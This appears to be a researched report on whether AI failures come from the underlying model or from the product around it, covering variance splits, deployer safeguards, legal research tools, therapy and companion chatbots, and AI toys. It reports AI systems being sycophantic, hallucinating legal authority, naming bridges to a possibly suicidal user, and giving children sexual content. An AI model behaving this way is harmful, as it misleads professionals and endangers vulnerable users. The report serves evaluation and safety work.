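(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because the grid has gaps. The largest is Gemini's sycophancy results, which Gringras excluded because a different version of Gemini had produced them.)

The choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variation as the choice of scaffold, but Gringras warns that the scaffold's small share "does not mean that scaffolds are safe".

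Map-reduce lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, or one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by only 0.8 points, so the scaffold's share of the overall variation is low.

Even the 7.3-point figure is an average of very different results. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 points on the misconceptions benchmark and raised them by 8.4 on the refusal benchmark. On sycophancy, it hardly changed the average for the five models tested, but the share of answers in which the model resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. A deployer who relied on the average would expect little change from either model.

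### Lost answer options

In map-reduce, the model first breaks a question into sub-questions. It answers each one in a separate call that contains only that sub-question. In a final call, it combines the answers and chooses from the options in the original question.

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the separate calls almost never included the options. Gringras checked 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in the text that went into the splitting step in 75 of them, but the options reached the first separate call in none of the runs, the second in 3 and the third in 5. Suppose a question mentions Robert and Margaret, asks which of them is forgetful, and includes "not answerable" as an option. If a call contains only "Who is forgetful?", the model has no indication that it may decline to choose.

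Gringras then put the options back into every call and repeated 200 questions, half on bias and half on misconceptions. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe:

| Model | Plain API | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

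Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the models and none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the damage on these two benchmarks, although the new version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped.

The experiment did not include sycophancy, so it is still unclear why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. One clue is that when sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus repeated these details about twice as often as Llama. But DeepSeek repeated them more often than either and lost only 4.2 points, so the repetition can't be the whole explanation.

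Customers rarely give a chatbot a list of possible answers, so a real product might never have this fault. Other scaffolds called map-reduce may not have it either. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 bias questions, a map-reduce scaffold built with the popular toolkit LangChain also gave each call the original question. It lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28. An investigator should therefore record the text each call receives as well as the name of the method.

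### Scaffold shares from 0.3% to 88%

Other crossed studies attribute anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the variation to the scaffold. MedicalHarness (Wang, Zhao and Ding) ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average across four types of task, the model accounted for 57.5% of the variation, the scaffold for 12.4%, their interaction for 11.9% and chance for 18.2%.

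*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% of the variation, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026). They argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model when comparable models carry out long tasks, citing examples from public leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of one set of programming tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard scaffold. On another set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a programming scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one.

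These examples show how large the gaps can get, but not what is typical, because Zhang and colleagues chose them to support an argument. Because different teams built the scaffolds, it is also hard to tell which part of a scaffold made the difference.

The same paper includes a controlled test of three models in three scaffolds. The published scores imply that the model accounts for about 3% of the variation, the scaffold for 88% and the interaction between them for 9%. *ShellBench* (2026) covers newer models and measures how often agents broke safety rules on everyday tasks. The model accounts for 75.5% of the variation in that rate and the scaffold for 4.7%.

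| Study | Models × scaffolds | Results it split | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | Average scores | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues (medical tasks) | 5 × 5 | Average scores | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| *ShellBench* | 11 × 5 | Average failure rates | 75.5% | 4.7% | At most 19.8% |
| Gringras | 6 × 4 (including the plain API) | Single answers | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
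| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | Single answers | 2.65% | 0.29% | 0.36% |

### Single answers and averages

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate the split. The last two studies in the table split the variation among single answers, each of which passes or fails, while the others split the variation among averages over many tasks.

In the worked example, the overall failure rate is 15%. If a failure counts as 1 and a good answer as 0, single answers have a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The product effect is 0.10 in either direction, which contributes 0.10² = 0.01, or about 8% of the variance. The model contributes 0.7% and the interaction 0.3%. The remaining 91% comes from differences between answers from the same model in the same product. Including these differences lowers the product's share from 88% to 8%, although product 1 still fails five times as often as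 product 2.

The same conversion brings the programming study's figures close to the medical study's. The model, the scaffold and their interaction together account for 3.3% of the variation among Dan and colleagues' single results. The model accounts for 80% of that 3.3%, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%. Leaving chance out of the medical results in the same way gives roughly 70%, 15% and 15%.

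### The choice of models and scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues also split averages, so arithmetic can't explain the 88%. They chose three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4. The scaffolds ranged from a bare one that never retried a failed step to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier point. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. Models this similar were unlikely to account for much of the variation. The paper's claim is limited to comparable models, so the 88% would not apply to a deployer choosing between a strong model and a weak one.

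Adding or removing models can reverse the result within one study. Wang, Zhao and Ding tested five models on questions about long patient histories. They found that the model mattered more than the scaffold across all five, but less across their three main models.

A single unusual scaffold can have as much influence. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents ask for clarification when a task is unclear. The rate varied more between its four scaffolds (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than between models (3.85 points). But 98.9% of the variance between scaffolds came from the difference between NullClaw and the other three, which had a standard deviation of only about 0.9 points among themselves. Without NullClaw, scaffolds would have seemed to barely affect how often agents ask.

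Some studies report ranges instead of shares. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), success rates ran from 4.3% to 21.1% across 12 models in one scaffold, a range of 16.8 points. GPT-5.5's success rate varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7's varied by 7.2 points across three. The range across models may be wider partly because the paper compared more models than scaffolds, and larger groups usually have wider ranges. It would be fairer to compare the average gap between two models with the average gap between two scaffolds.

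Researchers also can't safely guess which models will depend most on their scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) predicted that weaker models would gain more from a good scaffold. The gains differed between models, but with two of the scaffolds Claude Opus gained more than most of the weaker models.

For an investigator with a limited budget, adding products is probably better than adding questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well leaderboard rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of particular models in particular scaffolds scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone, which would have to hold in other scaffolds too, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Most of the leaderboards had tested only two or three scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the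 model rankings' scores by no more than about 0.10.

### Tasks and scoring

The scaffold matters more in some tasks than in others. In MedicalHarness, the scaffold accounted for 5.3% of the variation on clinical calculations and 25.4% on questions about long patient histories. The histories were too long for a model to read at once, so the results depended heavily on how the scaffold helped it find the relevant entry.

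On the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the choice of scaffold could make little difference for two of the three models, because both solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold. The third, Inkling, solved between 84.1% and 91.6% depending on the scaffold, so the choice would matter to a deployer using that model.

Scaffolds can also differ in how often they deliver an answer. On the clinical calculations and patient histories, the proportion of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons.

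Counting unsafe answers can mislead, because a product that times out gives no unsafe advice. *ShellBench* shows the same effect. Agents broke a safety rule 3.0 percentage points more often in Claude Code than in Codex, but among runs that produced files the gap was 0.5 points, small enough to be chance. An investigator should therefore report how often each product answered alongside how often it failed.

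The form of the question can change which model looks best. When Gringras gave models the same sycophancy questions with and without answer options, GPT-5.2 did best with options and Claude Opus 4.6 did best without them. Gringras scored the two versions by different methods, so the scoring may account for part of the change.

Scoring software can create a gap by itself. In one of Gringras's tests, a program that looked for the letter of the chosen answer mistook the word "I" in long replies for option I. One of the two scaffolds being compared tended to give long replies, so the mistake widened the gap between them from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the mistake by reading the answers, which an investigator should do before trusting any large difference.

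Two products can also fail equally often but in different ways. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a GLM model in two scaffolds on tasks that required the agent to gather evidence before acting. In one scaffold, the agent acted too early in 66% of cases. In the other, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, which is also 66% in total. Splitting the variation in the overall failure rate would have shown almost no scaffold effect. But if acting too early means paying a fraudulent invoice, the second scaffold is much safer, so the investigator should split the variation separately for each kind of failure.

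### A defect that every model has

The model can be at fault even when the model share is small, because the shares describe only differences between the models tested. A defect that all of them have raises the overall mean but adds nothing to the model share.

Suppose both models in the worked example have a further flaw that adds 20 points to the failure rate in either product:

| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
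|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 26% |
| Model B | 40% | 24% |

The overall mean has risen from 15% to 35%, but every combination is as far from the mean as before, so the split is still 8% for the model, 88% for the product and 4% for the interaction. The new flaw causes more than half of all failures but doesn't change the shares. The model's share would also be small for the nine models that wrote insecure C programs, because they made much the same mistakes. Likewise, a check missing from every tested product adds nothing to the product's share.

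A scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing the work itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the result. The scaffold handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple program with no AI model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty because it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

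In such a test, the model accounts for almost none of the variation, whatever the models are like. When the researchers left these decisions to the models and checked the records against the correct ones, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Neither change was enough on its own.

The program with no AI model was a useful warning because it gave the researchers a comparison from outside the group of models. Answers from competent people can also provide such a comparison. If people rarely fail but every model does, the models may well have a defect in common, even if differences between them account for little of the variation.

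A large share for the model can also mislead. If, in both products, model A fails in 0.3% of tries and model B in 0.1%, the model accounts for all of the variation even though both models rarely fail. The investigator should therefore publish the failure rate and number of tries for every combination of model and product, so that readers can see how common the failures are and calculate the shares on whichever scale they need.

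## Testing whether a deployer's safeguards reduce inherited failures

Most deployers cannot retrain the model they rent. If it invents deadlines or gives unsafe advice, they can switch to another model or add safeguards around the one they have. To find out whether a safeguard works, a deployer has to count both the failures it prevents and the ones it causes, such as refusals of harmless questions.

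### What each safeguard can catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Failures it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | Behaviour that the model can change when told to, such as answering off-topic questions | Gaps in the model's knowledge, and cases where it doesn't apply the rule | Refusals caused by a rule that is too broad |
| Retrieval of trusted documents | Fabrications on subjects that the documents cover | Misreadings of the right document | Answers taken from the wrong document or an outdated one |
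| Input and output filters | Problems visible in the text, such as a dangerous request or a copied line of the system prompt | False statements that look plausible | Blocked questions and blocked good answers |
| Human review | Errors that a competent person with enough time would notice | Subtle errors, and anything published before the review | Delay, and the reviewer's own mistakes |

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how much instructions can improve models' replies. They wrote a detailed system prompt based on clinical guidelines for therapists, then sent several models messages from imaginary clients with serious symptoms. The prompt greatly improved the replies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o still replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, and only about 45% of the time when the client had a delusion. The prompt had warned against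 going along with delusions, so a model may break a rule even in the cases the rule was written for.

Retrieval lets the model read an answer instead of recalling one, but it can also supply the wrong document. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the legal research product Lexis+ AI replied with a real case that a different judge had decided. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) think the search probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. A model with no documents might have invented a case, which a lawyer could discover by looking it up. A real case that doesn't support the answer takes longer to detect, because someone has to read it.

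An output filter can block an answer or send it back. If the model has refused a harmless question, the filter can't supply the missing answer, although the product could pass the question to another model. Filters are better at catching leaked instructions than invented court deadlines. The deployer knows the exact text of the instructions, but an invented deadline looks like a real one, so the filter needs to check it against a calendar or a statute.

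Some safeguards may make a failure harder to notice. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's research tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool removed citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the statements in place, which would leave a lawyer with no citation to check.

Human reviewers miss errors too. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Any checks the lawyers made had missed them. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. When Magesh and colleagues had a second person grade 48 legal answers using the same written criteria, the two graders agreed 85.4% of the time.

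### How many failures remain

If the model fails at rate p and a safeguard catches a share c of those failures, then:

**failures that remain = p × (1 − c)**

If a model gives a wrong deadline in 10% of its answers and a filter catches 80% of those errors, users will see a wrong deadline in 2% of answers.

Suppose the deployer adds another safeguard that also misses 20% of the model's failures. If the misses of the two are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the failures, and users see a wrong deadline in 0.4% of answers. If the two have exactly the same blind spots, both still miss 20%, and the new safeguard achieves nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss depends on r, the correlation between their misses:

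**share that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16 × r**

If an existing filter and a new safeguard each catch 80% of failures when tested alone, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, both will miss 12% of failures. The new safeguard will then catch only 40% of the failures that get past the filter. A deployer should therefore test an additional safeguard on the failures that the current ones let through.

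Filters also block good answers, and this matters most when the model seldom fails. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 2% of the time, and a filter catches 80% of bad answers but also blocks 5% of good ones. In 1,000 answers:

- Bad answers: 20, of which the filter blocks 16 and lets 4 through
- Good answers: 980, of which the filter blocks 49

About three-quarters of the blocked answers were good, and total failures rose from 20 to 53. That may be acceptable if the bad answers recommend dangerous doses of medicine, but not if they give the wrong opening hours.

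### Filters built on the same model

Many output filters are language models, and a deployer may use the same model to write answers and to check them. If the model learned a wrong deadline in training, it will probably write that deadline and then approve it.

There is some evidence that using the same model to check answers may not reduce its failures. The AI graders that Kim and colleagues tested accepted wrong answers that matched their own. In Gringras's tests, the rate of safe answers fell slightly when a copy of the same model criticised each answer.

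But a model can sometimes recognise failures it also commits. Moore and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade replies, including its own, by asking it narrow questions, such as whether the reply told a client who claimed to be dead that they were probably alive. To check this method, a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist classified 100 of GPT-4o's replies, and agreement was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The narrow question directed the model to what mattered, but a filter can use such questions only for failures someone has anticipated.

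A filter from another developer should have fewer of the same blind spots, but rival models share mistakes too. Begin and colleagues found that the errors of the agents they tested had a correlation of 0.68 when the agents ran on the same model and 0.40 when they ran on different ones. If the misses of two filters were equally correlated, and each filter missed 20% of cases, both would miss about 15% of cases on the same model and 10% on different models, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

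### Legal research tools with retrieval

Magesh and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests of commercial products that rely on retrieval. In spring 2024, they put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not later select the ones that caused errors. Of these, 80 were general legal research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption.

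An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. This is broader than inventing a case. An answer was incomplete if it was a refusal, did not address the question or gave no source for its main claims. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
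|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Anyone who counted only false answers would have rated the two products equally good.

GPT-4, which answered the same questions through OpenAI's API without any documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three products. This suggests that retrieval and the products' other safeguards help. But part of the advantage of Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI came from answering fewer questions. When they gave a direct response, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

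The GPT-4 baseline was not quite a bare model either, because the researchers instructed it to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". They wanted answers comparable to those of the legal tools, but the instruction may have led GPT-4 to attempt answers it would otherwise have declined to give. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much the products' safeguards help.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of an error per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or 26%. By that rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

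Magesh and colleagues also compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. (One hallucination can have several causes.) In one reasoning error, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in a video game, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the game's maker. Reasoning errors like this are the most likely to be inherited, because the model had the right text and misread it. Failures caused by retrieval come at least partly from the product.

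### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) described the comparison with Lexis+ AI as "apples to oranges". The criticism was fair because Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles and guides by the company's editors, while Lexis+ AI searches case law and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI's smaller collection also explains many of its incomplete answers. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

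Thomson Reuters responded to the Stanford study by saying that in its own tests its tool was about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). LexisNexis complained that the researchers had not contacted it and said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It still advertised the study's results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which highlights that its product was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

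The vendors' figures and the study's could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions and do not present their rates as estimates for lawyers' everyday use. They wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and a high failure rate on realistic hard questions is enough to refute it. But they point out that legal AI companies publish no benchmark results, so outsiders cannot check the vendors' figures.

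### Which models the legal tools used

An investigator has to know which model each tool used before calling any of these failures inherited. Magesh and colleagues say only that Westlaw's tool "appears" to rely on GPT-4. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had bought Casetext, which built legal tools on GPT-4. But Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) quotes the company as saying that its own tool was in development before it bought Casetext, although the tool drew on Casetext's work.

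When Lexis+ AI was still in preview, Ambrogi reported in *LexisNexis Enters the Generative AI Fray* that it used several models, including GPT-4, and chose between them according to the task. Magesh and colleagues do not name a model for Ask Practical Law AI.

The comparison with GPT-4 is therefore close to a test of inheritance only for Westlaw, and even there the GPT-4 versions may have differed. The study is good evidence that products with retrieval still hallucinate, but it doesn't establish that they inherited those failures from GPT-4.

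The products have also changed since 2024. By August 2025, LexisNexis's Protégé used versions of GPT, Claude and Mistral, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Launches Protégé General AI* (2025). Newer tests do not show conclusively how well these products work. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a study in which legal and general AI systems were at least as accurate as lawyers on research questions, but the legal systems tested were Alexi and two others, none of them from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), Thomson Reuters reports that experienced lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. The company designed that test, so it is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation.

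### Therapy chatbots and GPT-4o

Moore and colleagues also sent their ten test messages to five commercial therapy chatbots. The bots replied appropriately about half the time, compared with just under 80% for GPT-4o and 93% for 16 human therapists. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, did worst, at around 40%.

The test conditions favoured GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show that the products made a better model worse. GPT-4o had the researchers' system prompt, while each bot had its maker's instructions. Each bot also received all ten messages in one conversation, so earlier messages could have affected later replies. The five bots gave only 50 replies in total, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, and ten replies per bot are too few to rank them.

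The study also doesn't show that the bots ran on GPT-4o, because it lists their makers but not their models. The makers of one bot, Serena, trained it on therapy transcripts. Only "Therapist", a custom GPT from OpenAI's GPT Store, is certain to have run on an OpenAI model, and the version is unknown. No two of the five bots are known to share a model, so we can learn little about inherited failures from their combined score.

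The published replies allow a small comparison between the GPT Store bot and GPT-4o. In one message, someone who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges, which may be a sign of suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o expressed concern but then named several bridges. The GPT Store bot asked how the person was coping and named none, although it offered to look them up. In another message, the person believes they are dead, and neither GPT-4o nor the bot told them they were alive. The bot avoided the first failure but repeated the second. All the Llama models also failed on the second message, so that failure is not specific to OpenAI's models.

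### Companion chatbots that share a model

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to holding the model fixed. The researchers ran 960 simulated conversations between chatbots and users in a suicidal crisis. Three of the chatbots were characters on the companion platform Character.AI, and all three used its PipQueak 2 model, so they differed mainly in character.

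Each character had 120 conversations of 20 turns. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as agreeing with a harmful belief or discouraging professional care. These are the shares of conversations with at least five:

| Character | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Therapist | 92.5% |
| Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Best Friend | 85.0% |

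Making the character a therapist did not make it safer. The gap between the therapist and the best friend is only nine conversations out of 120, which could be chance. An inherited failure would explain the similar results, but so could instructions, settings or filters that all the platform's characters share. Liao and colleagues did not test PipQueak 2 outside Character.AI, and they acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of system prompts, training and product design.

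The study also included four general-purpose chatbots, whose rates ranged from 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82.5% for Grok 4.3. These chatbots used different models from the companion apps, and the researchers tested them through their public chat products, so their rates can't show how the apps' underlying models behave without a deployer's safeguards.

Grok detected the crisis in 85.0% of conversations but often still gave harmful replies. A filter that detects a crisis will therefore help only if the product then changes its reply. Adding a helpline number to the original reply would not be enough, because the harmful text would remain.

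### Comparing the bare model with the full product

None of these studies tested one product against the exact model inside it. A deployer can do this, because it knows which model it uses and can reach that model without its own safeguards:

1. Choose questions that customers really ask, including ordinary ones and ones that have caused trouble, and write down what counts as a failure.
2. Send every question to the bare model through the API, with the same version and settings as in the product but without the deployer's instructions, documents or filters.
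3. Send the same questions through the full product, including any human review.
4. Have someone score both sets of answers without knowing which is which, and count needless refusals and incomplete answers as failures.
5. Compare the two results for each question.

Suppose the deployer does this with 1,000 questions:

| | Product answers well | Product fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare model answers well** | 870 | 30 (failures added) |
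| **Bare model fails** | 60 (failures removed) | 40 (failures kept) |

The safeguards removed 60 of the model's 100 failures but added 30 new ones, so the failure rate fell only from 10% to 7%. That 30% drop understates the share of inherited failures the safeguards catch. The deployer needs to know how many failures were removed and how many were added, because inherited and new failures call for different repairs. The 40 that remain may require a further safeguard or a different model. If most of the 30 new failures are needless refusals, loosening a filter may be enough.

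The 40 failures kept may be inherited, but the deployer should check that the product still fails in the same way as the bare model on each one. If the bare model invents a deadline and the product refuses to answer, both responses count as failures, but the product has replaced a false answer with a refusal. That is often an improvement, and the deployer should count such cases separately.

Some changes will be due to chance. At the rate Wang and colleagues found for repeated tries through the same API, the results for about 31 of 1,000 questions would change between two runs of the bare model. Even without a safeguard, roughly 15 failures would seem to disappear and 15 new ones would appear. The deployer should run the bare model twice to see how many results change by chance, or ask each question several times and compare failure rates.

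A standard calculation called McNemar's test shows whether the overall improvement could be luck. It uses only the questions on which the two results differ:

**(removed − added)² ÷ (removed + added) = (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10**

If the safeguards made no overall difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 less than once in 500 tests. (This assumes one try for each question.)

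The deployer can find out which safeguard is responsible by repeating the test with each one switched off in turn. This can mislead when two safeguards catch the same failures, because switching off either one changes nothing and both look useless. The deployer can avoid this mistake by also testing each safeguard on its own. The deployer can also save the model's draft before it reaches the output filter, and then count which bad answers the filter stopped and which good ones it blocked.

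Testing for rare failures takes far more questions. If none of 300 answers recommends a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a product that handles 1,000 daily questions about doses would give about ten dangerous answers a day. The deployer should also repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a filter that caught 80% of the old model's failures may catch a much smaller share of the new model's.

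## The steps applied to AI toys for children

In November 2025, a teddy bear called Kumma gave researchers detailed answers about sex. Its maker, FoloToy, sold it with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default model. A month later, the same group of researchers reported sexually explicit answers from a toy bunny that its maker, Alilo, advertised as running on GPT-4o mini. The toys came from different companies but failed in a similar way on closely related models, so OpenAI's models were an obvious possible cause.

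### What PIRG asked the toys

The researchers work for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a yearly survey of dangerous toys. For the 2025 edition, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four AI toys for less than $200 each. One of them, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, which has no stated age range; Grok, a stuffed rocket that Curio makes for ages 3 to 12; and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen for ages 5 to 10. (Curio's Grok has no connection with xAI's model of the same name.)

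The researchers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, illegal drugs, violence and religion. They asked about mature topics both at the start of a conversation and during longer ones of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid mature topics, although Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject. In long conversations, Kumma became sexually explicit. When a researcher mentioned one sexual subject, Kumma explained it, asked a question about it and then introduced more explicit subjects.

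FoloToy's website also let owners choose a different model for the bear. When it ran on Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, along with a warning that matches are for grown-ups.

PIRG tested Alilo's bunny in late 2025 and again for its 2026 survey. It gave sexually explicit answers both times, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The table combines these results:

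| Toy and model | Dangerous objects | Mature topics, short conversation | Mature topics, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, GPT-4o | Gave places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Some information, then a change of subject | Sexually explicit |
| Kumma, Mistral Large | Explained how to light a match | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Alilo's bunny, advertised as GPT-4o mini | Gave places to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags (2026) | More reliable filters than in long conversations (2026) | Sexually explicit (2025 and 2026) |
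| Curio's Grok, model unclear | Gave a place to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3, model unclear | Gave places to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Could barely hold one |
| GPT-4o without a toy | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |

### What the comparisons leave out

Kumma's owners could change its model from a web page, so the bear was well suited to the model test. But Murray and colleagues published only one answer from Mistral, to a question about lighting a match, and no answer from GPT-4o to the same question. They published no sexual conversations with Kumma running on Mistral. So we know that Kumma could give a child unsafe instructions with another developer's model, but not whether changing the model would have stopped the sexual conversations.

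To find out, a tester could hold ten long conversations with the bear on each model, using the same opening messages. Suppose the bear became explicit in eight of the ten on GPT-4o and two of the ten on Mistral. If the models were equally prone to this failure, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. Murray and colleagues call their results a sample and give no failure rates.

The comparison between Kumma and the bunny changes both the toymaker and the model, because GPT-4o mini is a smaller, separate model. A crossed design would run both models in both toys. PIRG's results cover at most two of those four combinations, and they include no pair that differs only in the toy or only in the model.

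### How closely the failures match

Kumma and the bunny showed the same type of failure, and both described some of the same sexual practices. But any general introduction to the subject would mention those practices, so a model from another developer might well have listed them too. PIRG has not reported any unusual sentence or invented fact that the toys share.

The answers about household objects help even less. All four toys mentioned the kitchen, because that is where people keep knives, matches and plastic bags. These answers were also mostly correct. A general-purpose model that tells an adult where to look for matches is working as intended, and the answer is a failure only when it comes from a toy for a five-year-old.

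*AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a similar, later case. NBC News tested Contixo's plush cat in November 2026 and found that it described massacres and sexual violence in detail. Much of what it said would have been unremarkable in an encyclopedia, but Contixo marketed the cat to children as young as three.

One of Miko 3's failures almost certainly began before any language model was involved. Its speech recognition sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked the robot to dance, it explained how players of the game taunt one another. The researchers could see the mistake because Miko 3 displays what it has heard on its screen. Someone who had only the answer might have blamed the model for bringing up a violent game.

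### Which models the toys used

The evidence for which model a toy used is best for Kumma in November 2025. FoloToy named GPT-4o on Kumma's product page, and OpenAI then said it had suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). The suspension supports FoloToy's claim that it used OpenAI's models, but does not prove that GPT-4o wrote every answer.

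The only evidence that the bunny uses an OpenAI model is Alilo's advertising. Ars Technica reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that OpenAI was still checking in December 2025 whether Alilo used its API. If Alilo did not, the apparent link between the two toys would disappear.

Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive children's data, but doesn't say which model produces the toys' answers. Miko doesn't say which model Miko 3 uses. Its website describes another robot, Miko Mini, as "powered by GPT", while a case study published by Google seems to imply that Gemini helps provide safeguards for Miko's products. If both are true, a refusal from a Miko robot might come from a different developer's model than an ordinary answer.

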